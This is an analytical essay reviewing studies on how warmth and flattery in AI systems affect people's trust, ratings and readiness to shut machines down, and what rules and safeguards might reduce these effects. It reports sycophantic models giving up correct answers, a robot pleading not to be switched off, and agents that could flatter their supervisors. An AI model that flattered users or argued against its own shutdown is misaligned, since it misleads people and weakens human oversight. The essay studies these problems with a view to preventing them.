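A direct test of kind words would change only a system's manner, not its advice, and ask people about the system's honesty and goodwill. One experiment in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) came close to this.

Researchers asked 804 Americans to imagine being in one of four disputes from an online forum, such as a quarrel over household duties. Forum readers had judged the person in each dispute to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. Participants then read a reply from an AI that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. Some replies were neutral in tone, and others sounded like a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". The researchers used a language model to change the tone of the replies while keeping the content.

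Participants then rated from 0 to 7 how moral, truthful, considerate and genuine the AI was, and how much integrity and goodwill it had. Moral trust is the average of these six ratings. Regression coefficients in an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) imply the following differences from the neutral reply that told people they were in the wrong.

| What the AI told people | Neutral style | Friendly style |
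|---|---|---|
| They were in the wrong | 0 | +0.41 |
| They were in the right | +0.61 | +0.39 |

A friendly tone raised moral trust by 0.41 points when the verdict was unwelcome. People trusted the AI more if it took their side when its tone was neutral, but the verdict made almost no difference when its tone was friendly. Tone alone seems able to change how honest and well-meaning a system appears.

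The size of this effect is very uncertain, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.78. The main text of the 2026 version reports only the interaction between tone and verdict, at −0.57 instead of the earlier −0.63. Tone did not significantly change how much in the right people thought they were, or how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

The moral trust score also mixes beliefs about the AI with descriptions of its manner. Telling someone gently that they are in the wrong is arguably more considerate than telling them coldly, so part of the increase may be accurate. Separate scores for "truthful" and "has goodwill" would be more useful. Cheng and colleagues also did not ask whether the system's goals fit the user's interests, and even separate scores would not replace that question.

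### Agreement that passes for honesty

Friendly systems often agree with their users. Researchers call a model sycophantic if it agrees with its users or flatters them more than it should. Sycophancy goes beyond a minimal cue, because telling people they are right is part of a system's conduct, but it can win trust in a similar way.

In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds of conversation. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified for half of the participants and as unjustified for the rest. People rated the approving version 0.45 points higher on moral trust and 0.43 points higher on performance trust, which covers whether it seemed capable and reliable. They often called the approving chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Cheng and colleagues report that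 people mentioned objectivity about as often with the disapproving one.

Neither chatbot was objective, because the researchers had fixed both verdicts before the conversations began. So the experiment shows that people are poor at recognising a biased judge, but it doesn't show that they passed over an honest one. The experiment with imagined disputes is a better test of that, because its disapproving replies matched the judgment of the forum's readers.

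Trusting someone who agrees with you is not always a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you are 80% sure you behaved well. A frank adviser who judges correctly 90% of the time would agree with you in 74% of cases:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An adviser who guesses would agree in 50% of cases, a frank adviser in 74%, and a flatterer in all of them. Agreement is therefore some evidence that an adviser is competent and not guessing, but also slight evidence that the adviser is a flatterer. If you first thought the adviser was equally likely to be frank or a flatterer, agreement should lower your belief that the adviser is frank from 50% to 43% (0.74 ÷ 1.74). On this reasoning, the rise in performance trust is easier to defend than the rise in moral trust.

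Knowing that an adviser is an AI doesn't stop people from being swayed by its flattery either, and this can happen even when they trust it less. Cheng and colleagues gave 801 people the neutral replies and said that either a person or an AI had written them. Moral trust was 1.09 points higher when the replies were attributed to a person. Yet flattering replies swayed people's view of their own behaviour about equally under either label.

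Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured the behaviour and ratings of four versions of the same language model. They told one to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one to flatter mildly and one to flatter strongly, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In automated tests, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's factual answers. The researchers also gave the model each party's account of the same quarrel to see whether it would tell both that they were not at fault.

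Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. The last two columns show how much higher they rated each version than the accuracy-first one on five-point scales, after statistical adjustment.

| Version | Correct after repeated challenges | Cleared both sides of a quarrel | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% | 19.4% | – | – |
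| No special instructions | 59.6% | 24.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mild flattery | 44.7% | 40.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strong flattery | 8.7% | 62.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

The four versions did almost equally well on general knowledge questions when users didn't pressure them, so the instructions mainly changed how readily the model gave in to pressure. The accuracy-first version gave in least and got the lowest ratings. People also trusted it less than the version without special instructions (3.73 against 4.26). The strongly flattering version abandoned most of its correct answers when challenged, but its ratings did not differ significantly from those of the version without special instructions.

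The participants never saw those tests. They were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to find out which version would stand by a fact and had to judge the chatbot by how it talked to them. Naveed and Fain point out that they did not separate agreement from a warm tone, so either could explain the ratings. The lower scores for respect may also be accurate, if being contradicted felt disrespectful. The trust ratings are the most likely to be mistaken, but a person who trusts a chatbot in a discussion of plastic bags may not mean that its facts are reliable.

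They also cite research by Rathje and colleagues in which sycophantic political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. This could make the error harder to correct, since someone who is surer of her opinion has less reason to doubt a chatbot that shares it.

However, people can recognise flattery if someone asks about it. In an experiment from *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as far more sycophantic than others (*d* = 2.32). They saw large differences in uncritical agreement (2.17) and obsequiousness (1.85), and a smaller one in excitement (0.46). Milder flattery may be harder to spot. But the result suggests that a general question about trust can miss flattery that people would readily report. People may not think about flattery until someone mentions it, or they may notice it and not mind.

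### Benevolence, risk and politeness

Other studies have measured judgments close to alignment without using the word. In the Reddit experiment by Mao and colleagues, how humanlike the assistant seemed was linked to how benevolent it seemed, but not reliably to its perceived integrity or ability once the researchers controlled for how intelligent it seemed. If this pattern holds more widely, a humanlike manner might make a system seem kind without making it seem principled.

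Perceived risk is another such judgment. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* covers 1,256 people who used an AI financial adviser. Those who found it more humanlike tended to trust it more and so to see less risk in following its advice. But while people with little financial knowledge tended to trust the adviser's competence more and see less risk when they found it more humanlike, more knowledgeable people tended to see more risk.

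These are only correlations, but the pattern is worrying because the people who know least about finance are also the least able to check the advice.

The classic experiment on politeness to computers held the machine's behaviour fixed more strictly than any of these studies, and a chatbot that asks its user for a rating is much like the computer that asked about itself. But Heyselaar could not reproduce the result, so it is a weak reason to expect a bias today. Even in the original experiment, people may have said kinder things than they believed, which would distort their ratings but not their judgment.

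### What training for warmth does to accuracy

Whether these cues are valid is a separate question from how people respond to them. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tests part of it. The paper defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its output leads users to infer positive intent, which is close to attributed goodwill.

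The researchers had a language model rewrite answers from real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports 1,617 conversations. The researchers trained five models on the rewritten answers. After human raters confirmed that the trained models seemed warmer, the researchers compared them with the original models on questions with checkable answers.

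The warmer models made more errors on all four sets of questions. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for trivia, with an average increase of 7.43 points. The regression coefficient of 0.4266 means the training multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.53 (*e* to the power 0.4266). For example, a model that got 20% of its answers wrong before the training would get about 28% wrong afterwards.

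The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user also mentioned feeling sad, and was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. The warm models were least reliable when a user was vulnerable or mistaken, which is when an honest answer may matter most.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Warm models gave shorter answers, but controlling for length only reduced the average gap to 6.99 points. When the researchers trained three of the models on cold versions of the same answers, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, so retraining a model does not by itself make it less accurate. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test.

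So whether warmth is a valid cue depends on what a rater wants to infer from it. Among these models, the warmer ones made more factual errors and agreed more often with false beliefs, but warmth did not predict whether a model refused harmful requests. A rater who took warmth as a sign of honesty would have judged the less accurate models to be more honest.

The experiment shows what happens when someone makes a particular model warmer, which doesn't establish that the friendliest chatbot is the least honest. Companies that work hard on a model's manner may also work hard on its accuracy. Warmer products could then tend to be more honest, even if increasing either quality in a given model reduces the other. A rater choosing between products needs to know how warmth and honesty are related across products, and experiments on single models can't measure that.

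Ibrahim and colleagues also did not ask people how honest or well-meaning the models were. To conclude that warmth distorts judgments of alignment, we have to combine their evidence that warmth can predict worse answers with Cheng and colleagues' evidence that a friendly tone can raise moral trust. I find no reason in either experiment to think the two effects would cancel out, but the experiments used different models, tasks and measures.

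### Can warmth be good evidence?

McKee and colleagues' findings imply that perceived warmth is sometimes a reasonable cue for judging alignment. If a customer calls an assistant warm because it steered her away from an expensive contract, her impression is evidence about its goals. When raters know little about how a system behaves, giving some weight to an informative cue will improve their guesses.

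That defence works when the conduct produced the warmth. A friendly sentence is good evidence of a system's goals only if systems with bad goals would seldom produce it. People need time and attention to keep up a show of concern, which gives insincere people some reason not to bother. But a developer can make a program seem concerned in every conversation with one instruction.

Warmth might still be informative if training a model to sound kind also made it kinder in other ways. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, it did not. The trained models refused harmful requests about as often as before, and their accuracy fell. The researchers had predicted this fall because people who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or tell white lies, and a model that learns warm language from human text may learn these habits too.

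If that is right, a sympathetic phrase may be evidence that a model will try to please its user, even when the truth is unwelcome and pleasing them is not good for them. Users could easily mistake this for wanting what is good for them, because in most conversations the pleasing answer is also the helpful one.

The training in this experiment was also rather shallow, because it changed the wording of existing answers but not the help they gave. A developer might get a system that is both warm and honest by instead training a model on examples of people being kind and frank at once. Cheng and colleagues' participants seem ready to accept such a system, since they placed about as much moral trust in the friendly reply that said they were in the wrong as in the friendly one that took their side.

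A rater who reads one sympathetic sentence can't tell which kind of training produced it. Disagreement is more revealing, because a model trained only to flatter would never tell her she was wrong. But once developers know that raters look for disagreement, they can train a model to disagree a little too.

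## What do the cues mean for human oversight?

Overseeing an AI system includes both rating it and stopping it when something goes wrong. A supervisor who thinks too well of a friendly system might leave it running when she should switch it off. Researchers have tested a simple version of this decision by letting people switch off a robot they had just been talking to.

### A robot that asks to stay on

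In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, which a hidden experimenter controlled. They planned a week of activities with Nao and told it their preferences, such as pizza or pasta. With some people, Nao joked, talked about its birthday and said it was looking forward to carrying on. With the others, it kept to the task and only confirmed their answers.

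A voice from a loudspeaker then told participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For 43 of them, Nao said, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and added that it was scared.

Thirteen of these 43 people (30%) left the robot on, compared with one of the 42 who heard no objection (2%). The objection therefore raised this share by 28 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 13 to 42). There is no good evidence that friendliness changed what people did, since a sociable conversation did not significantly affect the decision (*p* = 0.24) or make the objection significantly more persuasive. But the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It would have been fairly sure to detect an effect only if friendliness had raised the share who left Nao on from, say, 7% to 29%.

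Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people hesitated before they first tried to switch Nao off. The table gives the averages in seconds.

| Conversation | Nao objected | Nao stayed silent |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.19 | 5.05 |
| Task only | 14.36 | 4.28 |

People hesitated longest when a businesslike robot pleaded with them. The researchers had expected the sociable robot to cause more hesitation. They suggest the plea was harder to make sense of when it was the first emotional thing the robot had said.

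The average of 14.36 seconds is less reliable than it seems. Its standard deviation is 15.39 seconds, so a few very long waits probably raised it. The averages also leave out everyone who never tried to switch the robot off. If a sociable conversation persuaded the most reluctant people to leave Nao on, their absence would have lowered their group's average.

People liked the sociable robot better, and those who liked it more felt slightly more stressed afterwards. But how much they liked it did not explain how long they hesitated before switching it off. A little stress hardly matters to someone who switches off a robot once, but a supervisor who has to do it every day might start looking for reasons not to, although nobody has tested this.

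The 14 people who left Nao on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Other reasons were that they had a free choice, wanted to see what it would do next or were afraid of doing something wrong. None of these reasons implies that they believed Nao cared about them. They were caring about Nao, and that response may need different safeguards from a belief in its goodwill.

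These people also lost nothing by leaving the robot on. They were unsure whether the voice had asked them to switch it off, since their average answer fell almost exactly between "request" and "free choice". Horstmann and colleagues describe earlier experiments with firmer instructions. In one, every participant showed compassion for a robot but still gave it what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest voltage. In another, everyone told to smash a small robot with a hammer did so. Sympathy for a machine may therefore affect people's actions mainly when the decision is left to them.

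Another experiment, by Bartneck and colleagues, found that people took three times as long to switch off a robot that had made agreeable and intelligent suggestions during a game. But that robot was competent as well as friendly, and it is reasonable to hesitate before switching off something useful.

Nao's behaviour most affected people who liked technology and had few negative feelings about robots. People with strongly negative attitudes took about the same time whatever Nao did. This matters for oversight because companies probably recruit many of their AI supervisors from the first group.

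### Following a robot that has already failed

People can also fail to overrule a machine because they overestimate its abilities, even if it does nothing friendly. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided 26 people to a meeting room and performed poorly for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. All 26 people followed the robot's directions, including the 13 who had just seen it fail.

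Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) gives more detail on the procedure and reports a total of 42 volunteers, including those in some smaller follow-up tests. A hidden researcher steered the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. In some sessions it went into the wrong room and circled twice before going to the right one. During the alarm, it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked door people had come in through. In one of the follow-up tests, it pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the route they knew was safe.

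The robot had lights and arms for pointing, but it did not nod, sympathise or express concern. The researchers suspect that people treated it as an authority under time pressure. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people had stopped trusting a robot that made mistakes.

This is evidence of over-reliance, not evidence about warmth. A supervisor who leaves an agent running because she thinks it knows best needs better information about its errors, but one who does so because it seems to mean well, or because she feels sorry for it, may already know about them. A friendly machine that people also think is infallible would be the hardest to stop, but neither experiment tested that combination.

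### Where a friendly manner could get in

Cues could affect oversight during training, long before anyone has to stop a system. Many developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their replies, and there is fairly good evidence that a friendly or flattering manner raises those ratings. Even a small bias could affect what a model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one round of training could raise a model's honesty by 0.1 points or its warmth by 0.6. Suppose also that raters add one point for each point of honesty and 0.21 for each point of warmth, the latter being the weight that Kadambi and colleagues' experiment implies for trust. The gain in honesty would raise the rating by 0.1 and the gain in warmth would raise it by 0.126, so training would favour warmth because it is easier to increase.

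Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had begun to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the training signal that had kept flattery in check. This is good evidence that ratings can push a model towards pleasing people, but it does not show how much of the push came from kind wording and how much from agreement.

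Public rankings are open to a similar bias. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. In *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang adjusted these votes for the length and formatting of the answers. Some models, such as GPT-4o-mini, then fell, while others, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rose. Length mattered most. Presentation clearly affects public votes, then. But length and bullet points are not signs of care, so it is only an inference that sympathetic phrases also affect votes.

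Expert testers may talk to a model for hours or days to find out how it behaves, but nobody seems to have measured whether its manner gradually wins them over. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment, ordinary users felt a little closer to a language model after each session, which is some reason to worry. But some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the flattering update's behaviour felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because its other tests and the reactions of a sample of users looked good, though the experts' impressions turned out to be more accurate than the ratings.

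Expertise in a subject may also help. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, people who knew a lot about finance tended to see more risk in a financial adviser they found humanlike. But in the earlier research the paper cites, experts saw more risk in some studies and less in others. A tester who understands language models also may not be an expert on the medical or financial question a model is answering. The paper cites another study in which people trusted AI-written medical answers more than doctors' advice, whether or not the answers were correct.

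Knowing how models work does not stop people from describing them as persons. Freire and colleagues point out that experts also use the language of intentions for AI systems. The researchers suspect that even a phrase like "ChatGPT says" makes it easier to think of the program as a speaker with something in mind.

The experiment with Nao is the closest evidence on how a supervisor might decide whether to stop an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. Applying it to an office takes several inferences, because the participants were students with no responsibility for the robot, and most agents have no body. Professional supervisors have instructions and something to lose, which should make them firmer than the students. But they may also work with the same agent for months and rely on it for their own work, which could make them more reluctant to stop it.

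An agent's objection may also be worth hearing. "Stopping now will leave half the customer records in the old format" might give a supervisor useful information about the task, while "Please don't, I'm scared" does not. Requiring supervisors to ignore all objections would protect them from pleading, but they would also miss useful warnings.

### Taking the style out

The most direct remedy is to remove the friendly wording before anyone rates a reply. A language model can do the rewriting, much as Ibrahim and colleagues had one warm up the tone of existing answers while keeping their content. Another method leaves the replies alone and corrects the ratings statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang fitted a model of this kind to the Chatbot Arena votes:

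log odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + *b* × (style of A − style of B)

Here *b* measures how much voters favour the style. If *b* is 0.2 and two equally good answers differ by one unit of style, the odds that the more stylish one wins are *e* to the power 0.2, or about 1.22 to 1, so it wins 55% of the votes. Subtracting the second term gives a ranking by estimated quality.

The formula can subtract too much, because gentleness sometimes makes an answer better, as when someone's father has just died. If good models also tend to be gentle, *b* will include part of their real advantage. Rewriting answers to remove sympathy has a similar problem, because the model doing the rewriting may also remove a useful caution or make a firm answer sound doubtful.

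Removing warmth from replies could worsen another bias, the preference for flattery. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined disputes, people placed more moral trust in an AI that took their side, but only when its tone was neutral. If those people had been rating replies for training, neutral wording would have made them favour flattering replies more. The experiment's estimates are uncertain, but they are a reason to test how a rewriting scheme affects raters' preference for flattery before adopting it.

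### Judging what the system did

Assessors can also look at a system's actions instead of its conversation. For an agent, these might be the files it changed, the money it spent and the permissions it asked for. Checking conduct can reveal a large difference that users' ratings do not show, as automated tests did in Naveed and Fain's comparison of four versions of a chatbot.

That study compared two kinds of measurement, however, and did not test whether people judge better from logs than from conversation. Logs written by an agent can also carry the same cues. A summary such as "I was worried about the customer, so I double-checked the refund" presents a routine step as an act of concern. A record made by separate software, with the time and amount of the refund, would leave less room for such framing. Logs also have gaps, since bad advice to a user may exist only in the conversation.

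A company could also separate the people who talk to a system from those who assess it. An assessor who has never worked with the system has no pleasant memories of it and no reason to be polite to it. But separation alone may not help much. In the experiments by Pereira and colleagues and by Lehmann and colleagues, a robot's attentiveness impressed people who only watched videos of it with someone else. Reading someone else's transcript is similar to watching those videos, so the assessor would also need to see a record of the system's conduct. No study seems to have tested this whole arrangement with AI systems.

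### Tests in which warmth and conduct disagree

A company could measure how biased its raters are by slipping test cases into their work. It would prepare an honest and a dishonest version of the same system, make a plain and a friendly variant of each, and compare how the raters scored all four. The scores below are invented.

| Version | Plain manner | Friendly manner |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5.8 | 6.2 |
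| Dishonest | 5.0 | 5.9 |

These raters can tell honest systems from dishonest ones when both have the same manner. But the friendly manner shrinks the gap in ratings from 0.8 to 0.3, and the friendly dishonest system is rated higher than the plain honest one. A company that tested only friendly systems would miss both effects. A test that varies manner and honesty separately is practical to run, since Cheng and colleagues' experiment had nearly this design, with tone and verdict varied separately. The company would still have to test the kinds of dishonesty it is worried about, because raters who catch an invented reference may miss a slanted recommendation.

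Asking raters more specific questions is an easier remedy. Participants in the research for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* easily recognised strong flattery when a questionnaire asked about it. A rating form could first ask whether the system ever disagreed with the user when it should have, and then ask for an overall score. This might fail with milder flattery, and raters would need to know when the system should have disagreed.

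AI judges, which are language models that score other models' replies, may share people's preferences because developers train them on human writing and often on human ratings. This may be so even though the judges do not get lonely or feel obliged to be polite. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, tested a related bias by taking answers that contained lists and adding reworded copies of the list items, which made the answers longer but no more informative. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded answers 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time.

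That result comes from models that are now very old and concerns padding rather than warmth, but it suggests that AI judges can have the same kinds of bias as human voters and that the size of the bias varies greatly between judges. An advantage of AI judges is that a developer can run the four-way test on them thousands of times at little cost and choose the judge whose scores change least with tone. Using a judge from the same family as the system it judges would be risky, because both may have learned to treat the same phrases as signs of good character.

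The experiments Horstmann and colleagues describe suggest setting rules in advance for when to stop an agent. People who were firmly instructed to act did so, while some who merely had permission did not. A company could tell supervisors to stop an agent whenever it opens a file outside its task, and to consider its objections afterwards. If stopping could do damage, a second person who has not been talking to the agent could check its reason for objecting. This is an inference from a few laboratory studies, and people's readiness to follow instructions would also lead them to follow a bad rule.

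### What would people lose?

Some people benefit when machines seem caring, and they would lose that benefit under a ban, even though a ban would be a simple way to avoid all these biases. People who read kind replies labelled as AI-written still felt quite well heard, and Louise's sympathetic answers helped anxious people stay in a better mood. According to Xinhua (2026), people in China use companion services for purposes including mental health support, childcare and elderly care.

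The same cue can help or harm people depending on how accurate the machine is. The young children in Breazeal and colleagues' study more often believed the robot that had paid attention to them. This would help them learn from a tutor that is right, but it would also help them learn the mistakes of one that is wrong. A patient may tell a sympathetic program about symptoms she would have left off a form, but the models Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer made more errors on medical questions.

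The cues mostly benefit the person using the system, and an assessor does not need them. A hospital could keep a gentle voice for its patients while its safety staff work from plain records. This compromise fails when developers train a model on patients' own ratings, because the patients comforted by the voice are then also judging the model.

### Is simulated care a deception?

Some philosophers object to simulated care even when it does people good. In *Robot Betrayal* (2020), John Danaher distinguishes three ways a robot can deceive people. It can mislead them about the outside world, for example with a false weather report. It can seem to have a feeling or ability that it lacks. Or it can hide an ability that it has, such as being able to keep recording with a camera while it seems to be looking away.

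Danaher thinks that hiding an ability is the most serious of these, and he is much less worried about apparent feelings. His view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, is that we can judge other people's feelings only by how they behave, so if a robot consistently behaved like a caring friend, we would have as much reason to call it caring as we do a human friend.

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (2021) that a robot can deceive people even if nobody intended it to, and that what matters is the effect on the person deceived. People who believe a robot cares may neglect human relationships or let it make decisions it is not fit to make. The Sharkeys worry most about those least able to see through the illusion, such as young children and people with dementia.

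Much of this disagreement depends on the word "consistently". Danaher's argument is about a robot that behaves well over a long period and in many situations. It gives little support to the idea that a single nod or a programmed "I'm worried about you" amounts to caring, because a friend who said kind things and did nothing else would not count as caring either. An apparent feeling can still have serious effects. Nao's fear was scripted, but it seems to have kept about a dozen people from pressing a button.

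The Sharkeys' argument is harder to apply to adults who know that a machine's concern is simulated and enjoy it anyway. If they have no false belief, it is unclear whether anyone has deceived them. They could still be at risk, since knowing that advice came from an AI did not protect Cheng and colleagues' participants from its flattery. But that would be a reason to object to the machine's influence rather than to deception, and telling people the truth about the machine would not remove that influence.

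### What the law restricts

The lightest rules only require companies to say that a chatbot is not human. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires a clear notice of this if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking the chatbot is human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law defines companion chatbots partly by their ability to meet a user's social needs, but it does not forbid them from sounding caring.

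New York's own reminder law took effect in November 2025, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*. A supporter quoted in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025) argued that a reminder interrupts people as they become attached to a machine. That is partly plausible, since an AI label makes people feel less connected to whoever wrote a message. But many still feel heard, so a reminder alone is unlikely to end the attachment.

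The law firm ZwillGen compares California's notice to a similar duty in the European Union. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The ban would not normally cover a sympathetic phrase, but it might cover an AI companion that used a lonely person's affection to sell him a ruinous investment.

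China regulates emotional influence more directly. Measures on humanlike AI services, issued by five government agencies, took effect on 15 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers must not cater to users excessively, make them emotionally dependent or manipulate them emotionally into harmful decisions. They may not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. If a user seems too dependent, providers must show pop-up reminders that the content comes from an AI, and further reminders after every two hours of continuous use.

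The Chinese measures also require providers to end the service promptly when a user asks to leave, and forbid them from using further conversation to keep the user there. A companion app that answered "Please don't go, I'm scared" would probably break this rule. Fines are capped at 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which is small for a large company, but the authorities can also order a provider to stop offering the service.

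New York's second law comes closest to a list of banned cues. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars a chatbot talking to someone under 18 from suggesting that it has human emotions or a personal relationship with the user. The chatbot also may not flatter, make emotional appeals or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. Each violation can cost the operator up to $25,000.

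A chatbot that displayed "That makes me sad", like the one in Schmidmaier and colleagues' experiment, would break this law if the user were 15. The evidence supports the ban on flattery, which has measurable effects on people's judgment, better than the ban on using personal information that a minor gave the chatbot in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiment, such memory did not make people feel closer to a model. Children may respond differently, but if they don't, this ban could prevent a tutoring chatbot from remembering that a pupil panics in exams, while doing little to prevent attachment.

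The Business Council of New York State made a broader version of this objection, arguing that the bill would in effect keep minors away from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The law exempts systems that only provide customer service, or research or technical assistance, if they cannot talk about anything else. A general chatbot that helps with homework would not qualify.

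California had the same argument in 2025, when its legislature passed a bill against chatbots that simulate a "humanlike relationship" with children, for instance by asking unprompted emotional questions. According to Newsday, the technology industry said the bill would take away tutoring systems and programs that detect early signs of dyslexia. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a ban on children's use of chatbots (DLA Piper, 2025).

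The law he signed instead, on 10 September 2026, focuses on how long children use chatbots and what happens in a crisis. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law sets time limits for minors and requires operators to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. According to Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors. Some adults may therefore get the version of a chatbot meant for children.

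OpenAI supported the California law. Companies also set their own rules, which tend to allow warmth but discourage its misuse. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should not be sycophantic. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude says it can give emotional support to people who rely on it, while showing that it cares whether they have other sources of support. A company can change such rules at any time, and outsiders cannot easily check how well a model follows them.

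These laws do little to protect people who supervise AI at work. New York's new law exempts systems that businesses use internally or for employees' productivity, California's 2025 law has a similar exemption, and China's measures exclude work assistants. These laws therefore don't prohibit an agent from flattering the engineer who oversees it, asking about her family, or pleading with her not to stop it.

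The EU's AI Act does more for her if the system counts as high-risk, a category that includes many uses in hiring, education and essential services. Once the duties for high-risk systems apply, providers will have to build each system so that a human overseer can interrupt it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These duties address the mistake people made in the smoke-filled corridor, but not the sympathy that kept some of Horstmann's students from switching off the Nao robot.
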